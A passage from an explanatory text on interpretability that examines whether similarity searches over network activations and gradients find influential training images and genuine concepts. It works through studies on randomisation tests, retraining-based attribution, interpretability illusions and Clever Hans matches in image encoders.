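| Gradients with Hessian | Dot product (influence function) | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradients with Hessian | Cosine similarity | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |

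Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine similarity of gradients, which passed the randomisation test and had the highest averages on the other two tests. But the averages for gradients cover all 13 models, while those for hidden layers cover only the seven neural networks, because logistic regression has no hidden layers. On those seven networks, gradients average about 0.72 on the subclass test, slightly below the 0.74 for all hidden layers.

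The difference is larger on CIFAR-10, the dataset most like an ordinary photograph collection. The next table gives the scores for cosine similarity.

| What the method compares | MobileNetV2, class | MobileNetV2, subclass | Small network, class | Small network, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Last hidden layer | **1.00** | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| All hidden layers | 0.97 | **0.71** | 0.71 | **0.50** |
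| Loss gradients | 0.99 | 0.54 | **0.99** | 0.43 |

MobileNetV2's last hidden layer always found an image with the right label, but it was hardly better than raw pixels at finding the right kind of object within a label. The network was trained to tell label A from label B, so its last layer probably retains little information about the difference between cats and ships that share a label. Melanomas with rulers are also a subclass without its own label, so an auditor looking for them shouldn't rely on the last layer alone.

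Someone who looks at ten results instead of one needs a stricter test, such as whether all of the first ten come from the right subclass. On MobileNetV2, they did for 16% of queries when the search used all hidden layers and for 6% when it used gradients.

Whether a similarity measure passes the randomisation test also depends on the dataset. Cosine similarity over all hidden layers failed because the two rankings had correlations of 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment. The last hidden layer passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on Segment. On CIFAR-10, the correlations for all hidden layers were below 0.1 for both networks, so these results give no reason to avoid comparing all the layers for photographs.

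### Why dot products fail

The dot product favours long vectors regardless of the query, for both gradients and activations. Hanawa and colleagues found that this bias dominated the results on CIFAR-10. For many different queries, the influence function and the plain dot product selected the same few training images, which had very long gradients. Cosine similarity did much better because it ignores length.

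An image's gradient tends to be long when the network gives its label a low probability, so many of these images are probably atypical or have the wrong label. They don't explain well why a photograph shows a cat, but they can change the weights a lot during training, and removing one could affect many answers. So the influence function's score of 0.372 on the class test doesn't show that it estimates influence badly.

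### The label is part of the gradient

Gradients have an advantage on the class test that activations can't have. Hanawa and colleagues show this for logistic regression. Let p be the list of probabilities that the model gives to each label, and let e be a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The difference r = p − e is the residual. For two examples with inputs x and x′, the cosine similarity of the gradients is

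cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

The same formula gives the gradient of a neural network's last layer if x is the last hidden layer's activations and the last layer has no bias terms.

In an invented example, the labels are cat, dog and truck. The query gets probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the network predicts "cat" and the residual is (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). One training image has activations identical to the query's, and therefore the same probabilities, but is labeled "dog". Another has somewhat different activations and is labeled "cat".

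| Training image | Residual | Similarity of residuals | Similarity of activations | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "dog" | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) | −0.93 | **1.00** | −0.93 |
| Labelled "cat" | (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.00 | 0.80 | **0.80** |

The activation search returns the dog and fails the class test. The gradient search ranks the dog far below the cat, although the dog and the query have identical activations in the last hidden layer. In that layer, the dog ranks lower only because of the label.

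With two labels, as in the subclass test, the residuals have a cosine similarity of 1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. For logistic regression, a gradient search is therefore a search on the raw inputs that leaves out every example with a different label. Leaving out those examples was enough to raise the subclass score from 0.31 to 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.53 to 0.72 on AGNews. Residuals can't distinguish a cat from a ship if both have the label A, and Hanawa and colleagues found that residuals alone scored around chance on the subclass test.

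### Agreement with the label or faithfulness to the model?

The class test mostly measures agreement with the predicted label. A program that returned a random training image with that label would score 1, and it would probably pass the randomisation test too, since random rankings barely correlate with each other. It would fail only the subclass test, scoring about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 if each merged class contains five of the original ten.

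Filtering an activation search by the predicted label would likewise raise its class score to 1 without revealing anything more about the network. The filter could also hide the most useful results. If a melanoma with a ruler has nearly the same activations as a benign mole with a ruler, an auditor would want to see the benign mole because it suggests the match comes from the ruler.

Hanawa and colleagues designed the two tests with labels to measure plausibility, meaning whether an explanation convinces a user. Only the randomisation test concerns faithfulness, and it is a minimum requirement. Passing it shows that the ranking depends on the trained weights, but not that the retrieved images share a feature the network used or that they had any effect during training.

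### Removing the images and retraining

Showing that training images caused an answer requires retraining the model without them, or a good estimate of how retraining would change the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the datamodels method, which trains many models on random subsets of the data. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the output for one test image from which training images were in each subset. Each training image's coefficient is its estimated influence on that output. According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), methods like this typically need tens of thousands of retrained models. TRAK is an approximation that needs less compute. It compares compressed gradients and averages the result over a few models.

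In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) used retraining to check how well similarity finds influential images. They trained an image generator on 100,000 captioned photographs from COCO and generated 110 pictures. For each picture, they ranked the training images by a given method, removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000, and retrained the generator from scratch. If the removed images were important, the new generator should have a higher loss on the picture. The table shows the increase in loss, in thousandths.

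| Method | Time per query | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
| Pixels | 0.6 seconds | 3.59 | 3.64 | 3.98 |
| DINOv2 embeddings | 0.03 seconds | 3.89 | 4.29 | 6.26 |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.01 seconds | 4.18 | 4.69 | 6.44 |
| DINO embeddings | 0.01 seconds | 4.76 | 5.60 | 8.06 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 5.18 | 5.77 | 7.05 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | **5.83** | **7.13** | **10.70** |
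| Embeddings trained to predict influence | 0.02 seconds | 5.28 | 6.44 | 9.35 |

DINO and DINOv2 are image encoders trained without labels. The unlearning method adjusts the generator to forget the picture, then checks which training images the generator now reconstructs less well.

Removing random images raised the loss by about 3.5 regardless of how many were removed, so that increase probably comes from retraining. Beyond that increase, removing the 500 nearest images by DINO had 54% of the effect of removing the 500 selected by unlearning, and removing the 500 nearest by CLIP had 29%. Similar images were therefore more influential than random ones, but similarity search missed many of the most influential ones. With 4,000 images removed, DINO did better than TRAK, so a method that uses gradients isn't always more accurate.

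The choice of encoder mattered a lot, and the newer DINOv2 did worse than DINO. Wang and colleagues then trained an embedding to reproduce the unlearning method's rankings, starting from DINO's image embeddings and CLIP's text embeddings. The 500 nearest images in this embedding had 76% of the effect of those chosen by unlearning. So similarity search can find influential images fairly well when the embedding is trained on measured influence.

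Other work on image generators also finds that similarity is a useful but incomplete guide to which training images influenced an output. *GUDA* (2026) estimates the influence of groups of training images. Average CLIP similarity was sometimes competitive at ranking the groups, but typically worse at picking the most influential one. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) found that influential training images resembled the generated picture when the training set was small, but less so as the set grew, possibly because a larger set contains many images that could each supply the same feature.

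The evidence from classifiers is more favourable to similarity. Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*, retrieved neighbours with an encoder trained without labels. Their predictions of the effect of removing training images rivalled those of methods that need far more computation, some of which require as many as 300,000 trained models. *f-INE* (2025) estimated influence for a ResNet50. In its examples, the most influential images had the same class as the test image and similar content. The lowest-ranked images typically had similar content too but came from other classes, like the dog with the wrong label for the query.

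These similarity searches use a separate encoder, so they would return the same images whichever network someone was examining. They would fail the randomisation test completely, yet they can still predict influence, because influence depends heavily on the training data, which different networks can share. Because the encoder is separate, the results don't show how well a network's own activations would predict influence.

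An auditor may care more about why the network responds to rulers at all than about why it gave one answer. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question by estimating the influence of training examples on a concept direction instead of on a single test example. The most direct test is still to remove every photograph with a ruler and retrain the network, as Xiang and colleagues did with coloured patches.

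### Gradient similarity in language models

Some of the evidence for comparing gradients comes from small classifiers. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested the same measure on a language model with 1.2 billion weights. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase 988 prompts and answers from the model's training data, then compared each paraphrase's gradient with those of the original and four other training examples with similar wording. The original's gradient should have the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase's.

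It did for 99.3% of the paraphrases. When the language model then wrote new answers for the same paraphrased prompts, accuracy fell to 21.8%, where guessing gives 20%. With 988 examples, that 1.8-point difference from guessing could easily be chance.

Accuracy improved when Hinterleitner and colleagues used only part of the gradient. They divided the model's weights into 113 components and repeatedly added the component that most improved accuracy. A small selection reached about 36% on the model's own answers, and less than 5% of the weights was enough to reach 99.8% on the paraphrases. They selected the components by accuracy on this same task, so the 36% may be somewhat too high.

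The low accuracy matters because someone auditing a language model usually wants to explain text that the model wrote. Accuracy may be low because a model's own text gives a weak gradient signal. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 and samples words according to its probabilities, the residual for that word is −0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 the rest of the time, which averages to zero. The gradient for any one answer would then be mostly due to chance. Hinterleitner and colleagues don't test this explanation.

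The original example may also not have been the most influential one. The model may have learned to write a particular answer from many other documents, and Hinterleitner and colleagues didn't retrain it to find out. They argue that passing their test is necessary because a method that can't recognise a paraphrase's source can't rank influence reliably. The full gradient passes the test for paraphrases, but *Integrated Influence* (2025) cautions that similar gradients may not always mean high influence.

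## Do the retrieved images share the concept a person sees in them?

A search ranks images by the network's activations, and a person then decides what the top images have in common and acts on that judgment. An auditor who decides that a skin classifier responds to rulers will look for more rulers and perhaps retrain the classifier to ignore them. This won't help much if the classifier was responding to printed numbers.

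### Looking only at the top

Suppose a neuron's highest activation in some dataset is 10, and the nine images that activate it most all show dog snouts. 1,000 images activate it above 5, but only 300 of them show a dog snout. The next table divides these 1,000 images into bands and gives the typical number of snouts in 20 random images from each band.

| Activation | Images | Images with a snout | Share | Snouts in a sample of 20 |
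|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19 |
| 8 to 9 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 16 |
| 7 to 8 | 120 | 72 | 60% | 12 |
| 6 to 7 | 250 | 85 | 34% | 7 |
| 5 to 6 | 550 | 76 | 14% | 3 |

The decline is obvious after looking at 100 images. If the other images mostly show buttons, wheels and camera lenses, the neuron probably responds to dark round things on a paler background, and dog noses happen to activate it most.

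To estimate the overall share of snouts, the viewer has to weight each band by its size. This gives 31%, close to the true 30%. The unweighted share in the sample is 57%, because the top bands are overrepresented.

Real neurons can behave like this. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe a neuron in a late layer of ResNet50 whose highest activations are for snow and skiing, while many of its lower ones are for dogs. To find out whether lower activations matter, they set each of the network's channels to zero in turn and measured how much the accuracy and the loss changed on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for only 0.258% of the total change, though this was nearly nine times their share of the photographs. The top 10% of photographs accounted for 31%, and the bottom half for 23%.

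*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces a method for naming neurons automatically, reports a similar problem. The names fit the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images in the top 1% and 5% began to show quite different things. Colours were more consistent than objects, probably because the dataset had few images of any one kind of object.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore labels each range of a neuron's activations separately. But some ranges may not have an interesting theme. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that some ranges get labels such as "Sky OR Blue", which are similar for most neurons, and that activations in these ranges matter less to the network's predictions.

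### Labelling a sample affordably

Checking a name across the whole range takes a lot of labelling. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that labelling a whole dataset for one neuron and one name would cost about $600 with three paid raters per image. A small random sample is cheaper but may miss the concept. If 1% of images contain it, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of including none of them.

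Their solution is importance sampling. It is more likely to pick an image if the neuron's activation and an estimate of whether the image contains the concept are both far from average. The estimate comes from an image-text model that takes little compute to run. Each image is then weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of being picked, so an image with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same accuracy. Sampling by activation alone also helped, but less.

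Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters also make mistakes about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. Among 1,000 images, 10 of which contain the concept, a single rater would correctly say yes to about 9 and wrongly say yes to about 129. Assuming raters' errors are independent, an image has only a 6% chance of containing the concept if exactly two of three raters say yes, and a 75% chance if all three do. Oikarinen and colleagues use these probabilities as labels instead of a majority vote.

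A model's developer or an attacker can also alter a model so that its top-ranked images mislead.

### The same neuron in another dataset

A neuron that responds to dark round things would look like a snout neuron in a collection of pet photographs and a button neuron in a clothing catalogue. Sampling images across the neuron's whole activation range might not reveal the mistake, because the catalogue may contain few dark round things other than buttons.

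Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this problem in a language model. BERT turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and the researchers looked for the sentences with the highest values for one of these numbers, neuron 221. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels had characters taking things out of a pocket or briefcase.

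The researchers then checked how common this was, using 624,712 sentences from four datasets. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top results or random sentences.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top results for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top results for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
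| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions gave patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear theme in the top results is not evidence that a neuron or direction has a special role in the network.

At least one of the two people saw a pattern in 52% of the sets of random sentences, which shows how easily people find patterns. The human study in *Concept Retrieval* had no such baseline for how often people see a shared concept.

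Bolukbasi and colleagues think the illusion has two main causes besides human error. Each dataset occupies a different region of BERT's activation space, and within each region, sentences about similar things are close together. A dataset's top ten sentences for any direction come from the edge of that dataset's region, where they are likely to be close together and so share a topic. In another dataset, the top sentences for the same direction come from the edge of a different region and share a different topic.

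The evidence for the first cause is strong, because a linear classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. The evidence for the second is weaker. The researchers scored the top sentences from 0 to 1 on how closely they resembled each other in the way near neighbours do. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are very low.

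Some meanings carried over between datasets. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs. This held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce.

The study covers only text, and the researchers suggest looking for the same illusion in images. A simple precaution is to count how many sources the top results come from. If the top 20 skin photographs all come from one hospital, the search may have matched the effects of that hospital's camera rather than a feature of the skin. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this check for language-model neurons, whose top examples came from at least two parts of a large text collection.

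### Boats and water

A search that seems to find boats may be finding water, since most photographs of boats also show water. To tell which, the viewer needs photographs that show only one of the two. Looking at more results wouldn't help, because nearly all of them show both. The next table gives invented average scores for four kinds of photograph.

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| **Boat** | 9 | 2 |
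| **No boat** | 7 | 1 |

Water in an image raises the score by 6 or 7, while a boat raises it by only 1 or 2. So this search would rank an image of an empty lake above one of a boat on a trailer, even if 95 of its top 100 results contained boats.

A network can use an object's surroundings to help classify the object. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, the map of a middle layer of GoogLeNet has areas that look like plain water, with no animals in them. The activations in these areas support labels such as "starfish", "sea lion" and "hippopotamus" as well as "seashore". A search based on these activations could return many photographs of hippopotamuses by matching only the water around them.

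If the dataset has no boats on land, the two explanations will fit equally well until someone collects or makes such images.

### When the concept is too rare

A nearest-neighbour search always returns as many images as the user asks for, even if the dataset contains fewer good matches. If only three of 10,000 photographs contain a ruler, a perfect search will rank those three first and fill the rest of the top 20 with 17 other photographs. These will probably contain something that resembles a ruler, such as a straight pale edge. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the search finds straight edges, even though it found all three photographs with rulers.

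If the dataset contains no rulers, the results may still look like a coherent set, and the first result can have a high score. When the scores of 10,000 unrelated images follow a bell curve, the best one will typically be almost four standard deviations above the average. Someone judging whether a score is high should compare it with the best scores for concepts that are definitely absent from the dataset.

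It also helps to add a few photographs that contain rulers and search again. If they rank first by a wide margin, the search works and the dataset probably has few or no similar rulers. If they rank 400th, the empty result is only weak evidence that the dataset has no rulers. The added photographs should come from the same kind of camera as the others, or they may stand out because of the camera.

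### Tracing a match back to the pixels

A network's training task determines which images it treats as similar. A network trained to tell dog breeds apart must detect details of ears and coats but need not detect furniture. If it retrieves two photos of dogs on similar sofas, a person may name the shared concept "sofa" even though the network matched the dogs' ears or coats.

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced a method called BiLRP that estimates which parts of two images made them similar. It starts from the dot product of their activation vectors, which is a sum over units. For each unit, layer-wise relevance propagation divides the activation among the parts of the image. If Rₘ(i) is the contribution of part i of the first image to unit m, and R′ₘ(j) that of part j of the second image, the contribution of the pair is

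R₁(i)R′₁(j) + R₂(i)R′₂(j) + …,

with one term per unit.

In an invented example, two photographs each show a garbage truck and a printed logo, and the first truck has lettering on its side. One unit responds to trucks and another to text.

| Unit | First photograph: truck | First photograph: logo | Second photograph: truck | Second photograph: logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
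| Text | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The activation vectors are (2, 4) and (3, 4), so their dot product is 22. The two trucks contribute 2 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 6, and the two logos contribute 0 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 12. The other 4 comes from multiplying the activation for the lettering on the first truck by the activation for the logo in the second photograph. More than half of the similarity therefore comes from the logos, although a person would probably say the photographs match because of the trucks.

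In a ReLU network without bias terms, the contributions always add up to the dot product. Cosine similarity divides them all by the same number, so each pair's share stays the same.

To test BiLRP, Eberle and colleagues trained a small network to count matching digits in two six-digit sequences, so they knew which pairs of digits should contribute. BiLRP came closer to the right answer than three simpler methods. They then applied it to the last convolutional features of VGG16. Two birds matched by their eyes, as expected, but a horse's muzzle matched a sheep's head. In another pair, both photographs showed a large animal, but the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one photograph.

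They also found that similarity between faces depended mainly on the eyes or the nose in the late layer, and on more of the face in a middle layer. To check whether this mattered, they trained linear classifiers to identify 605 people from each layer's activations. The classifier was right 62% of the time with the middle layer and 19% with the late one. VGG16 was trained to name objects, which doesn't require its last layers to keep the details that distinguish one person from another. A search for a particular person using the late layer would return faces, but often those of other people.

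### X-rays that match by their labels

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP on image encoders trained without class labels. People often use these encoders for search because they aren't tied to one set of categories.

PubMedCLIP is CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. It treated pairs of chest X-rays from COVID-19 patients as similar, which seems right, but BiLRP traced the similarity to writing on the images. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary by BIFOLD, the institute behind the study, explains that PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on writing from CLIP.

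A classifier built on PubMedCLIP's embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%. But on the part of the test data that came from many different sources, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the images of people without it (10 of 25, so the exact rate is uncertain).

CLIP matched two ordinary photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched the same photographs by the trucks. All three matched photographs of fish by the people in them and hardly responded to the fish.

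Kauffmann and colleagues then trained classifiers on each encoder's embeddings and changed the test images. The next table gives the accuracy for eight types of truck and 16 types of fish, with an ordinary supervised network for comparison.

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
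| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised network | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy but barely affected the other encoders, as the explanations had suggested. When the researchers removed the channels in an early layer that responded most to text, CLIP's accuracy with the logo rose back to 85.0%. This evidence is fairly convincing because they changed only the logo and then only the channels. The result for fish is less clear because photographs with people may simply be harder to classify, and the supervised network also lost two points on them.

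The training tasks plausibly explain these matches. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar vectors to different crops of the same photograph. A person in the centre appears in most crops, so recognising the person is often enough to match them. Writing and faces help CLIP match images with captions. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such effects come more from the training method than from the data. But CLIP also learned from different images than the other two, so comparing it with them can't fully separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

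In a search for rulers, CLIP might match photographs by their printed numbers and so also return photographs with a timestamp. Repeating the search with an encoder trained differently is an easy first check, since it may not make the same error.

### Checking a name

These checks test different explanations for a set of results, so passing one doesn't make the others unnecessary. For a direction that seems to represent rulers, an auditor could do the following:

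1. **Label new images.** One person names the concept from some of the top results. Someone else, who can't see the scores, labels a fresh sample from across the whole range. The measure of fit should penalise names that are too broad. "Straight edge" fits every ruler, so it would do as well as "ruler" on the top 20. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests for this by adding the concept's label to random images that don't contain it, which should lower the score. Precision at k can't fall when someone adds labels, so it fails this test. The correlation between the labels and the activations passes, according to Oikarinen and colleagues.

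2. **Include random queries.** Viewers also judge results from random queries, along with sets of random images, without knowing which sets are which. If they name a concept in nine of ten sets from the real search and eight of ten from random queries, their finding a concept says almost nothing about the chosen direction.

3. **Try an untrained network.** The auditor runs the same kind of search on a network of the same design with random weights. The randomisation test compares only the two rankings, but here the auditor also compares how many rulers each search finds. Even an untrained network's activations depend on colour and brightness, so it might find black circles fairly well. If it does as well as the trained network, the search hasn't shown that the trained network learned anything about the concept.

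4. **Search a second dataset.** Photographs from another hospital should also rank highly if they contain rulers. The auditor should keep the scale of each unit from the first dataset, or the search itself will change along with the images. If the top results now show surgical tape, "ruler" was probably too narrow a name.

5. **Remove the concept.** The auditor makes the same edits as when testing whether the ruler affected a diagnosis, but now measures the concept score. Replacing the ruler with skin might lower it from 8 to 2, while replacing skin elsewhere barely changes it.

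The auditor could make the last check more specific by erasing only the numbers on the ruler. If the score still falls to about 2, "printed numbers" is the better name, and the next search should include photographs with timestamps.
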